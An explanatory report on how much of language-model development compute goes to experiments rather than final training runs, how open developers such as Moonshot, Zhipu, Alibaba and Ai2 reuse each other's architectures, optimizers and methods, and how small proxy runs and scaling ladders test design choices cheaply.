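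More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that exploration still dominates at the frontier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. By the formula above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million on H800 chips, so Anthropic would have needed about 20 of them in six months to use up even half the bill. This is only a rough check, since the most capable Claude models may have used more operations, and newer chips do the same work for less money.

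### What Ai2 recorded for Olmo 3

Ai2 knows what its experiments cost because it logged them. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million chip-hours for the Olmo 3 family, which includes reasoning and non-reasoning models in two sizes. The final runs took 1.49 million chip-hours, or 17.8% of the total. At $2 per chip-hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and everything else cost about $13.7 million.

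| Stage | Final runs (chip-hours) | Experiments and failed runs (chip-hours) | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, long documents and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
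| Total | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

The mid-training and data mixing stage stands out because Ai2's trials of data sources and mixtures took almost 40 chip-hours for every chip-hour of the final runs. Pretraining has the lowest share in the last column only because its final runs were so long, and it still used more hours of experiments than any other stage. Together, these two stages account for 76% of the hours outside the final runs, so a developer who could copy Ai2's base-model recipe would avoid most of that expense.

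Developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last few runs, according to an appendix on training costs from the publisher Manning. For Olmo 3 the ratio was about 12, near the bottom of that range. The expensive part of its reinforcement learning was generating answers, many of them more than 10,000 tokens long. The chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for those answers.

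The 82.2% leaves out synthetic data, which Ai2 generated in another 4.87 million hours on AMD chips at a government supercomputer. An hour on one of those chips does less work than an hour on an H100, so energy is a fairer basis for comparison. Exploratory compute, including synthetic data generation, used 84% of the total energy, based on the estimates in Morrison and colleagues' paper.

Olmo 3 needed far more exploration than Ai2's earlier models did. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. It reports 459 megawatt-hours of electricity for experiments and 913 for what it counts as final runs. Experiments therefore used half as much electricity as the final runs, or a third of the total. The 2026 paper gives the earlier result as about 50% of total compute, which makes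 the increase look smaller than it was. However, the 913 megawatt-hours include several models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. If those count as exploratory, the earlier share rises to about 40%.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the number of training stages. A developer that only pretrains has one set of choices to test, while Ai2 had at least six for Olmo 3. This must be part of the explanation, but experiments took 68.5% of the compute even in Olmo 3's pretraining, so Ai2 was also exploring more within that one stage.

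The Olmo 3 result falls within the 77% to 90% range that Denain and Wu's estimates imply for the three companies. The two methods are very different, so their agreement is good evidence that experiments cost more than final runs at both large and small developers. But Ai2 runs some experiments to publish the results, and a company that only wanted a good model might have run fewer.

### How much a follower can save

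These shares set a limit on what a developer can save by borrowing other people's findings. Suppose exploratory compute is a fraction e of the original developer's total, and a follower who wants an equally good model of the same size skips a fraction s of it. The follower's cost, as a fraction of the original, is

c = 1 − s × e

If exploratory compute is 80% of the total cost, a follower that skips half of it pays 60% of the total, and one that skips all of it pays only for the final run, which is 20%. Borrowed findings can therefore cut the cost by at most a factor of five, or a factor of ten if the exploratory share is 90%.

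| Developer | Exploratory share | Cost after skipping half of it | Limit after skipping all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 90.4% | 55% | 10.4 times cheaper |
| Zhipu | 87.7% | 56% | 8.1 times cheaper |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | 82.2% | 59% | 5.6 times cheaper |
| MiniMax | 77.4% | 61% | 4.4 times cheaper |

A follower who skips only half the experiments cuts its costs by a little under a factor of two in every row. Large savings require skipping nearly all of them. With an exploratory share of 80%, skipping nine tenths of the experiments makes a model 3.6 times cheaper, and skipping all of them makes it five times cheaper. A developer who borrows most of a recipe but still has to work out the data mixture alone would save well below the maximum.

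The limit also assumes that the follower spends nothing on making borrowed ideas work. This costs money even when a team reuses its own work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from the recipe for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The team had to test everything again at the larger size, and it had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem.

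If adapting borrowed ideas costs a tenth of what the original developer spent in total, the fivefold limit drops to 3.3 and the tenfold limit drops to five. The higher the limit, the more this cost reduces it.

Another reason the tenfold figure is probably too high is that OpenAI's exploratory compute in 2024 included research for models it had not yet released, and possibly for some it never will release. Someone copying GPT-4.5 could skip that research, but OpenAI could have skipped it too if GPT-4.5 had been its only goal. Experiments would therefore make up a smaller share of compute for a single model than for the company as a whole.

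The formula covers only borrowed findings. A developer who starts from another's finished weights also skips part of the final run. Hugging Face points out that training an existing model on a trillion more tokens is cheaper than training a new one on ten trillion. Such a developer could save more than the limit, but would have to keep the size and design of the original model.

Cutting spending on development compute to a fifth would also reduce a company's total expenses by much less than that. Epoch AI found that compute for research and development made up 59% of Zhipu's expenses in the first half of 2025 and 45% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters. Staff made up another 23% at Zhipu and 15% at MiniMax. If Zhipu had cut its spending on development compute to a fifth, its total expenses would have fallen by 47%. Using other developers' findings might also let a company hire fewer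 researchers, though it would still need people to understand and adapt those findings.

### Do followers run fewer experiments?

If followers skip experiments, a larger share of their development compute should go to final runs. Denain and Wu tested this prediction on three companies. OpenAI was at the frontier in 2024, while MiniMax and Zhipu were behind it and had far less money.

MiniMax fits the prediction, with a final-run share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, which is separate evidence that it was learning from a competitor. Zhipu does not fit, because its final-run share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and counting the hardware Zhipu owns would bring the two closer. If the estimates for Hailuo are too high, MiniMax may not fit either.

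SmolLM3 gives the prediction more support. The main pretraining run took 276,480 of the project's 437,760 pretraining chip-hours, or 63%, even after the restart. Final runs took about 21% for the same stages of Olmo 3. Hugging Face had chosen a standard design close to Llama's, and it advises others to start from a proven model too.

But SmolLM3 differs from Olmo 3 in other ways that would raise the main run's share of the total. Hugging Face trained a very small model on 11 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Ai2 used for a model ten times the size, which makes the main run long compared with the experiments. Hugging Face had also already run the experiments behind earlier datasets such as FineWeb-Edu, and SmolLM3's total doesn't include them.

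Three companies would be too few to compare leaders with followers even if the estimates were precise. OpenAI is the only leader among the three, so anything unusual about it in 2024 would look like a difference between leaders and followers, and 2024 may have been an unusual year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's final-run share could easily have fallen by half in a year without any change in how much it learned from others.

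Growth also distorts the followers' shares. A company that is expanding quickly is paying for experiments whose results will appear in later, larger models, so its final-run share looks low. By Epoch's figures, Zhipu spent $183 million on development compute in the first half of 2025. If that is on the same basis as the $216 million for the year ending in June 2025, its spending was more than five times that of the previous six months. A one-quarter delay between spending and release may be too short to correct for this.

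The prediction also has a weakness that data from more companies would not fix. A follower that avoids $50 million of experiments by reading other laboratories' reports can spend the money on its own experiments, to find something the leaders have missed, instead of on a bigger final run. Its final-run share would then be the same as a leader's, although it had saved $50 million. A low share like Zhipu's is therefore weak evidence against reuse. Measuring the saving directly would require knowing which experiments a developer skipped because somebody else had published the answer, and company accounts do not record that.

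## What do open developers reuse from one another, and how does that save money?

In May, Lambert (2026) argued in *How open model ecosystems compound* that Chinese developers may be able to keep building very large models for longer than outsiders expect, because they learn so much from each other's published work. Lambert starts from the fact that most development compute goes to experiments. Suppose six companies want to know whether a new kind of attention works in a large model. If they all keep their results private, all six must pay for the test. If one publishes a detailed report, the other five can adopt the design after a much smaller check of their own. Nearly all the leading Chinese developers publish such reports, so each avoids part of the cost of experiments.

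This lowers the cost of developing the next model, but not necessarily the price of using an existing one as is. Lambert thinks someone who does that will almost always pay more for an open model, because closed providers share their hardware among a huge number of customers. Some 2026 prices don't fit this claim. Zhipu's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, an open-weight model released that August, gives a discounted cost of $0.045 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about a tenth of what that level of performance had cost before. Lambert's claim holds up better for a company that rents chips to run the model itself, since those chips sit idle whenever its own staff aren't using them.

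Open-source software saves money differently, by letting users share the cost of repairs and new features. A company that fixes a bug in the Linux kernel can send the fix to the maintainers, and then every other user has it too. But a user who notices that an open-weight model is bad at Portuguese tax law can't find the responsible numbers among a trillion parameters, correct them and send them back. The user can train a private copy further, but the developer has no reliable way to combine thousands of such copies into the next version. As Lambert points out, almost all the cost of improving the model therefore stays with its developer.

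Developers get feedback from users. Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before its release to see what users thought of it. Companies also collaborate on the software that runs models, which makes it much more like Linux than the weights are. vLLM (2026), whose free software many companies use to serve models, worked with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD to prepare for Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights.

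### Which costs each kind of artifact removes

| Public artifact | What a borrower can skip | What the borrower still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The search among designs, and large comparison runs | Small tests, and fitting the design to its own model and chips |
| Optimizer or training algorithm | Inventing the method and making it stable | Finding good settings |
| Weights | Pretraining, with all its experiments | Post-training |
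| Dataset | Collecting and filtering text, and trials of different mixtures | Checking that the data suits its purpose |
| Training and serving software | Months of engineering | Adapting the software to its own hardware |
| Report of a failure | Repeating the failed run | Working out whether the failure would happen in its own model |

Reusing finished weights saves the most money. The stages that produce a base model, including their experiments, took 79% of all chip-hours for Olmo 3. A developer who starts from someone else's base model skips those stages, as many Western companies do. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes startups and researchers that use each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model as a stronger base, a teacher or a source of synthetic data. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, existing products would keep working but would gradually fall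 behind.

Reusing datasets could also save a lot, but the strongest open-weight developers rarely publish theirs. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3-Flash on its own collection of 30 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek kept the data for V3 private. Ai2's experiments on mid-training and data mixtures took 29% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3. A follower that had to repeat them but could copy everything else would pay 47% of Ai2's total cost, compared with 18% if it could skip them too. The true figure is probably higher than 47%, because some of the pretraining experiments must also have been about data.

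### Linear attention, from a research paper to Kimi K3

The best-documented case of reuse is a replacement for standard attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every new token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store information about every earlier token. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead. For each token, the model computes a key k, a value v and a query q. It adds the value to a matrix S under that key, and later reads the matrix with a query:

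S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, output = S_tᵀ q_t

This memory never erases anything, so in a long text old entries interfere with new ones. A 2021 design called DeltaNet looks up what the memory already holds under a key and replaces a fraction β of it. In December 2024, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting factor α, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the whole memory at each step:

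S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Gated DeltaNet averaged 55.3 on a set of language tests, against 52.3 for a standard transformer. A hybrid that added sliding-window attention layers, which compare each token only with a limited number of recent ones, averaged 56.4.

Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with a version of ordinary attention in Qwen3-Next in 2025 (*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, 2026). Moonshot then modified Gated DeltaNet in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), replacing the single factor α with a separate factor for each dimension of the key, and called the result Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Separate factors let the model keep some features in memory while it clears others, which a single factor does not allow (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Songlin Yang co-wrote both the Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear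 papers, so some of the know-how may have reached Moonshot through Yang as well as through published work.

Moonshot still had to do a lot of testing. In *Kimi Linear*'s ablations, small models with three KDA layers for every full-attention layer did best, with a validation perplexity of 5.65 (lower is better) against 5.77 for full attention alone. The hybrid scored 5.81 when it used the original Gated DeltaNet's output gate, which controls how much each layer passes on. If Moonshot had copied the published design without testing its parts, its hybrid would have looked slightly worse than the full attention it was meant to replace. These differences are small and come from models with 653 million active parameters, so they are only rough evidence about larger models.

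Zhang and colleagues then ran an expensive comparison, training four versions of a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens each: one with full attention, one with Gated DeltaNet, and two with KDA that handled word order differently. Together these runs used 5.6 trillion tokens, almost as many as the 5.7 trillion for the model that Moonshot released. The chosen KDA model scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.2 with full attention and 47.9 with Gated DeltaNet. It could also generate text up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens. Moonshot published the results, the model and the KDA code, so another developer could see how the designs compared at this size without paying for the runs.

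In *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), Ai2 tested the older Gated DeltaNet by replacing three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with it and keeping nearly everything else the same. Ai2 took the code from Flash Linear Attention, the public library where Moonshot had put its KDA code. Before the main run, it compared several designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer worked best overall. Moonshot had already published the three-to-one ratio, so Ai2 spent some compute on a known answer, but it also learned that the exact ratio matters less than using a hybrid at all.

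Ai2 also doubled β in the erasing step, which lets the memory reverse the sign of a stored entry. In theory this helps a model keep track of things that change, such as the variables in a running program, but in the small tests it made little difference to how well the models scaled. The finished Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer.

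A borrowed architecture can make the final training run cheaper as well as spare a developer some experiments. The size of the gain depends on what the design replaces. Moonshot estimated that Kimi Linear needs about 1.16 times less compute than full attention to reach the same loss. Ai2's 35% saving in tokens is a factor of about 1.5, but Ai2 replaced layers limited to a window of recent text and compared larger dense models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Closed laboratories can read these papers too, and a design doesn't narrow the gap if they have also adopted it.

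By July 2026, Moonshot had scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the model as essentially a much larger Kimi Linear. Of its 93 layers, 69 are KDA layers. The main new part is a compressed form of mixture of experts that Nvidia had used in Nemotron 3 Ultra. It took about 19 months to get from the Gated DeltaNet paper to a model near the frontier.

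Zhipu adopted KDA a month later. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 layers of DeepSeek's sparse attention. It also uses a DeepSeek method that splits the main path through the network into four parallel streams. Zhipu modified the sparse attention, which uses a small "indexer" to pick which earlier tokens get a full comparison. The indexer itself becomes slow at a million tokens, so Zhipu merged every four of its keys into one. Ideas have also travelled back to the inventors, and two of the three people behind Gated DeltaNet cite Kimi Linear in their follow-up, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026).

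### DeepSeek's design in Kimi K2

Moonshot based the general layout of its previous flagship, Kimi K2, on DeepSeek-V3. It kept DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information stored about earlier tokens, and its large set of small experts. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, which made the model better for the same computation per token. It also halved the number of attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, from 128 to 64, which reduced the computation needed for long inputs. Moonshot had to run its own scaling experiments to make those choices, but DeepSeek had already shown that a model of this general kind could be trained.

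Developers also reuse optimizers, the rules that turn each batch of errors into changes to the weights. Moonshot took Muon, a public optimizer that gets more out of each training token than the usual choice, and found that it could become unstable in large models. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduces a fix called MuonClip, which limits the weights that produce attention scores when those scores grow too large. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Such jumps can force a developer to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the run, so a published fix can save the next team money.

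A year later, Zhipu and Alibaba were using Muon, according to a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted. Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek again in Kimi K3.1 Pro. It kept all 69 KDA layers but replaced the other 24 attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which uses no more than 2,048 earlier positions for each new token.

### GRPO

DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in February 2024 and later used it to train R1. It is a way of doing reinforcement learning. The older standard method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score, so that training can reward answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without this network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage A depends on how its score r compares with the rest of the group:

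A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Developers who use GRPO save the memory and compute that the second network would need. Alibaba used it for Qwen 3, and Ai2 used a modified version for Olmo 3. Ai2 dropped the step that divides by the standard deviation, as other researchers had recommended, because this division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It also removed a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

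Moonshot trained Kimi Linear with its own algorithm but had a problem that Ai2 also faced. The software that generates answers quickly computes slightly different token probabilities from the software that trains the model, and this mismatch can make training unstable. Both teams used a published fix, truncated importance sampling, which corrects for the difference but caps the size of the correction.

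Using GRPO, a free algorithm, didn't make Ai2's reinforcement learning cheap. Experiments and failed runs still took 92% of the chip-hours for that stage. Most of the work is in choosing the tasks and settings and keeping the whole system running, while the algorithm itself is only a few lines of mathematics.

### Reports of failures

A report that an idea failed can save other developers as much money as a report that one worked, but companies have less reason to write it. According to gmagazine, Alibaba's report on the architecture of Qwen3.8-Next describes an attempt to remove the explicit position signals that attention layers use to determine how far apart two tokens are. The change made no measurable difference in pretraining, but after post-training the model often failed to stop generating text. A developer who relied on pretraining results alone would have discovered this problem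 only after paying for most of the model's training.

Such reports may not hold for other models. Moonshot and Zhipu removed the same position signals from models they released. Those models use KDA, which controls forgetting more finely than Alibaba's Gated DeltaNet and may therefore convey word order better. That explanation is a guess, and a follower would have to test it.

MiniMax reached a different conclusion about linear attention. While developing its M2 model, it found that linear attention seriously weakened reasoning that combines several facts, especially in texts of more than 32,000 tokens. It went back to full attention for M2, and M3 uses sparse attention with no linear layers. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have all made the opposite choice. Reading each other's reports has saved these companies experiments, but they still disagree about linear attention.

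### What developers keep to themselves

Companies often take a public tool, improve it internally and keep the improved version private. Lambert thinks this will have to become less common if open development is to keep its cost advantage, because the public version falls behind and the next company has to redo the improvements. Some open-source AI companies sell the better private version as their product.

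Reinforcement learning at large scale is the clearest gap in what open developers can reuse. In May 2026, Lambert wrote that no truly open recipe existed for training large mixture-of-experts models this way. Two months later, Moonshot filled part of the gap by releasing, along with Kimi K3, the software that ran 51 million small virtual machines in which the model practised its tasks, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Another developer can now run practice environments in the same way, but still needs the tasks and a way of scoring them, which are expensive. After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, Lambert reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he had heard the training environments on sale in China were of fairly poor quality, so researchers spent much of their own time building them.

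Differences in hardware limit reuse. Zhipu serves GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips that have less memory and slower memory access than Nvidia's. It started from SGLang, a public program for running models, but had to build a dedicated engine on top to get acceptable speed. The finished system was three times as fast as Zhipu's first attempt on the same chips. Most of that work would be of little use to a company running Nvidia chips.

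### Why there is no shared base model

Lambert thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to train their models from a single shared base as long as models keep improving quickly. A shared base would seem to save more money than reports do, since the companies would pay for pretraining only once. But he argues that building a leading model means fitting data, hardware and software to each other and changing all of them every few months. A company that used a shared base would have to wait for the others before it could change any of them.

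The history of Kimi and GLM supports this. In 2025, Moonshot used DeepSeek-V3's layout but wanted half as many attention heads. In 2026, Zhipu wanted KDA in a model about a ninth the size of Kimi K3 and suited to different chips. Each could take the part it wanted more easily from a technical report than from a finished set of weights. They paid for more pretraining than they would have with a common base, but kept the freedom to try something different. Even so, Lambert expects that open developers may eventually have to pool resources as the largest training runs become too expensive for any one of them.

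### Cooperation and rivalry

Lambert visited China and got the impression that its laboratories are far more like "an ecosystem than battling tribes". In private, researchers spoke of their competitors with respect, most of all DeepSeek. They feared ByteDance, which keeps its leading model closed. Researchers often move between companies, as they do in California, and presumably take what they have learned with them.

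A reader who works at one of these laboratories disagreed with Lambert in the comments on Interconnects, writing that "Tribalism between Chinese labs is real", though probably less dramatic than in some American ones, and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Another reader, who had toured Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, found that most founders named other Chinese startups as their main competitors but still respected them. Lambert spoke to people at many companies as a guest on a short trip, while the lab employee presumably knows one company well. Their accounts are compatible if researchers admire each other's work and also want to beat it.

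Reuse doesn't require much goodwill between developers. Zhipu didn't need Moonshot's help to use KDA, because the paper and the code were public. A company that releases its weights also gives away little by describing the architecture, since anyone who runs the model needs that information. Weights reveal much less about the training data or the practice tasks. Rivals have good reason to keep those private, and a follower has to pay for them again.

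## How can a design choice be tested for a small fraction of the cost of a full run?

Developers test design choices with proxy runs on small models, which are cheap because training compute depends on two numbers multiplied together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (for a mixture-of-experts model, the active ones) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

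Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.15 × 10²⁴, or 9,600 times as many. On H800 chips at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the small run costs about $270 and the large one about $2.6 million. A developer could train 96 of the small models for 1% of the cost of the large run.

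Shrinking the model further saves even more compute, because developers usually shorten the training too. Halving both cuts the compute to a quarter. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million.

### How often small runs pick the better dataset

Small runs are useful only if they rank the candidates in the same order as large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do. The team, mostly at Ai2, trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds (which set the starting weights and the order of the data). They ranked the datasets by how well the 1-billion-parameter models did on ten multiple-choice tests, then calculated the share of dataset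 pairs that the smaller models put in the same order, which they call decision accuracy.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right, where guessing would get half. That is a good result for so little compute, but the 1-billion-parameter models used only about 44 times as much. The study therefore doesn't show how well a small model predicts the best data for a run thousands of times larger.

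The experiments took about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour. Ai2 published all the models and datasets so others would not have to repeat the work. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used them to test new ways of scoring small models, some of which took about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute.

After choosing its datasets, a developer must decide how much of each to use. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the method Ai2 developed for Olmo 3. The team trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different random mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts scores from the proportions. It then searched for the mixture with the best predicted score that did not repeat scarce data too often. The method needs about three runs per group of data, so 24 groups take 75 runs. At 100 tokens per parameter,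 the 75 runs together use about a third of the compute of the $270 run.

Even smaller models can give less reliable rankings. Chen and colleagues found that rankings of data mixtures from models with at least 15 million parameters were similar to those from 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters, the size used in an earlier method called RegMix.

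Ai2 also kept changing its datasets during development, and each change could alter the best mixture. Chen and colleagues kept the old proportions among the unchanged datasets, which required 74% fewer proxy runs than a full search and still achieved 95% of the improvement. An outside developer that adds its own data to Ai2's published mixture could probably save compute this way too.

### Scaling ladders

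A scaling ladder is a set of models of increasing size trained with the same recipe. The developer fits a curve to the models' results and extends it to predict how the full-size model will perform. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used one to predict test scores for two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Their ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four lengths of time. The 16 runs took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models combined.

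The prediction has two steps. The first predicts the loss L on a test's correct answers, which falls as the model gives those answers a higher probability:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The small runs determine A, B, α, β and E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to convert the loss into a percentage of correct answers. The curve is flat while the model scores no better than chance, then rises steeply and flattens again near the top. When the team skipped the loss prediction and predicted scores directly from N and D, the average error was over 30 percentage points.

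With both steps, the predictions for four of the eight tests were within two points of the real scores, and the average error over all eight was about four points. That is accurate enough to tell whether a planned model will be worth training, but it may not be enough to choose between two promising recipes, which may differ by less than four points. Comparing ladders can still work if both predictions are wrong in the same direction.

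In DataDecide, eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size, for the same compute. In theory, extrapolation should do better, because it can predict that one dataset will overtake another. It may have failed to partly because Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. If data and parameters always grow together, the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of ladders with a fixed ratio.

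Pretraining loss is much easier to predict than test scores. In 2026 the Marin project, which trains fully open models, built a ladder called Delphi. The team registered a forecast in advance for the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, and the forecast was right to within 0.2%, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the Delphi models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that the fit used 81 small runs and that the 25-billion-parameter run took about 300 times as much compute as the largest of them.

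Published ladders let outsiders test forecasting methods they could not otherwise afford to check. *Meta Models* (2026) forecasts another public Marin run, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. The researchers froze the forecast on 25 August 2026, using four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run. The early measurements from the large run made the forecast better. This suggests that developers could also save money by starting the expensive run, comparing its first few percent with the forecast, and stopping if it is falling short.

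A developer can also estimate part of the scaling curve from other developers' models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) draws on results from 485 published models and finds that different model families often improve with size in similar ways. One run of a new design, combined with estimates from other families, can be enough to predict how a larger version will do. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that Arcee, an American open-weight developer, used two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, both as products for users and as tests of the recipe for the large one.

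### Benchmarks that can separate two candidates

Some benchmarks are too noisy to show which of two small models is better. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one training run, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points. A one-point gap between models trained on two different datasets may therefore be noise.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's third study of small experiments, measured this problem on 30 benchmarks. It defines signal as the difference between the best and worst scores among models of similar compute, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. The ratio of signal to noise predicts whether small models will rank datasets correctly much better than either measure alone. Its correlation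 with decision accuracy was 0.79.

The most effective improvement came when Heineman and colleagues scored the benchmark by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of by the number of correct answers. A small model may fail every problem in a mathematics test, yet better training data can still make the right solutions slightly more probable. The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion.

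| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
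| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

The improvement in mathematics is of limited use to a developer who wants to know which model will solve more problems. Heineman and colleagues scored both the small and large models on probabilities, so the 90% measures how well probabilities in small models predict probabilities in larger ones. When Magnusson and colleagues used probabilities in small models to predict correct answers in larger ones, decision accuracy rose to 80% for programming but stayed close to chance for mathematics.

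Ai2's small-scale tests for Olmo 3 also used bits per byte. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) reports that, in a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the new Olmo 3 data led to worse predictions of ordinary web text than the Olmo 2 data, but better predictions of mathematics and code. If the team had looked only at web text, it might have kept the old data.

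### Carrying settings over to a larger model

The best hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, change with model size. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, the highest learning rate fell from 0.00097 at 190 million parameters to 0.0003 at 7 billion. Finding the best values at full size would take many full runs, so developers search on a small model and transfer the results to the full-size one.

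A developer can avoid searching for settings at full size by fitting a formula that predicts the best setting for each model size. DeepSeek and others have published such formulas, which another developer can try before paying for its own search. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes an alternative method, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rate of each layer according to the model's width so that the best overall settings stay the same as the model grows. The paper reports using a 40-million-parameter model to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with a search that cost 7% as much as pretraining. With a few examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 72.4% on HellaSwag, against 66.4% for a model trained with the original settings.

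Settings are harder to transfer from a small model to a large one when the models use mixture-of-experts layers. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) finds that the best learning rate carries over when the number or size of the experts changes, as long as the share of active experts stays fixed. The largest open-weight models activate only a small share of their experts. A small model that activates the same share uses its chips inefficiently, as *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) points out, so the test saves less money.

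Poor settings can also make a good idea look useless. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon and two similar optimizers trained models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 carefully tuned optimizers and finds a smaller benefit, with the best speedup falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot's use of Muon in Kimi K2 shows that the optimizer works in a very large model, but not how much compute it saves there.

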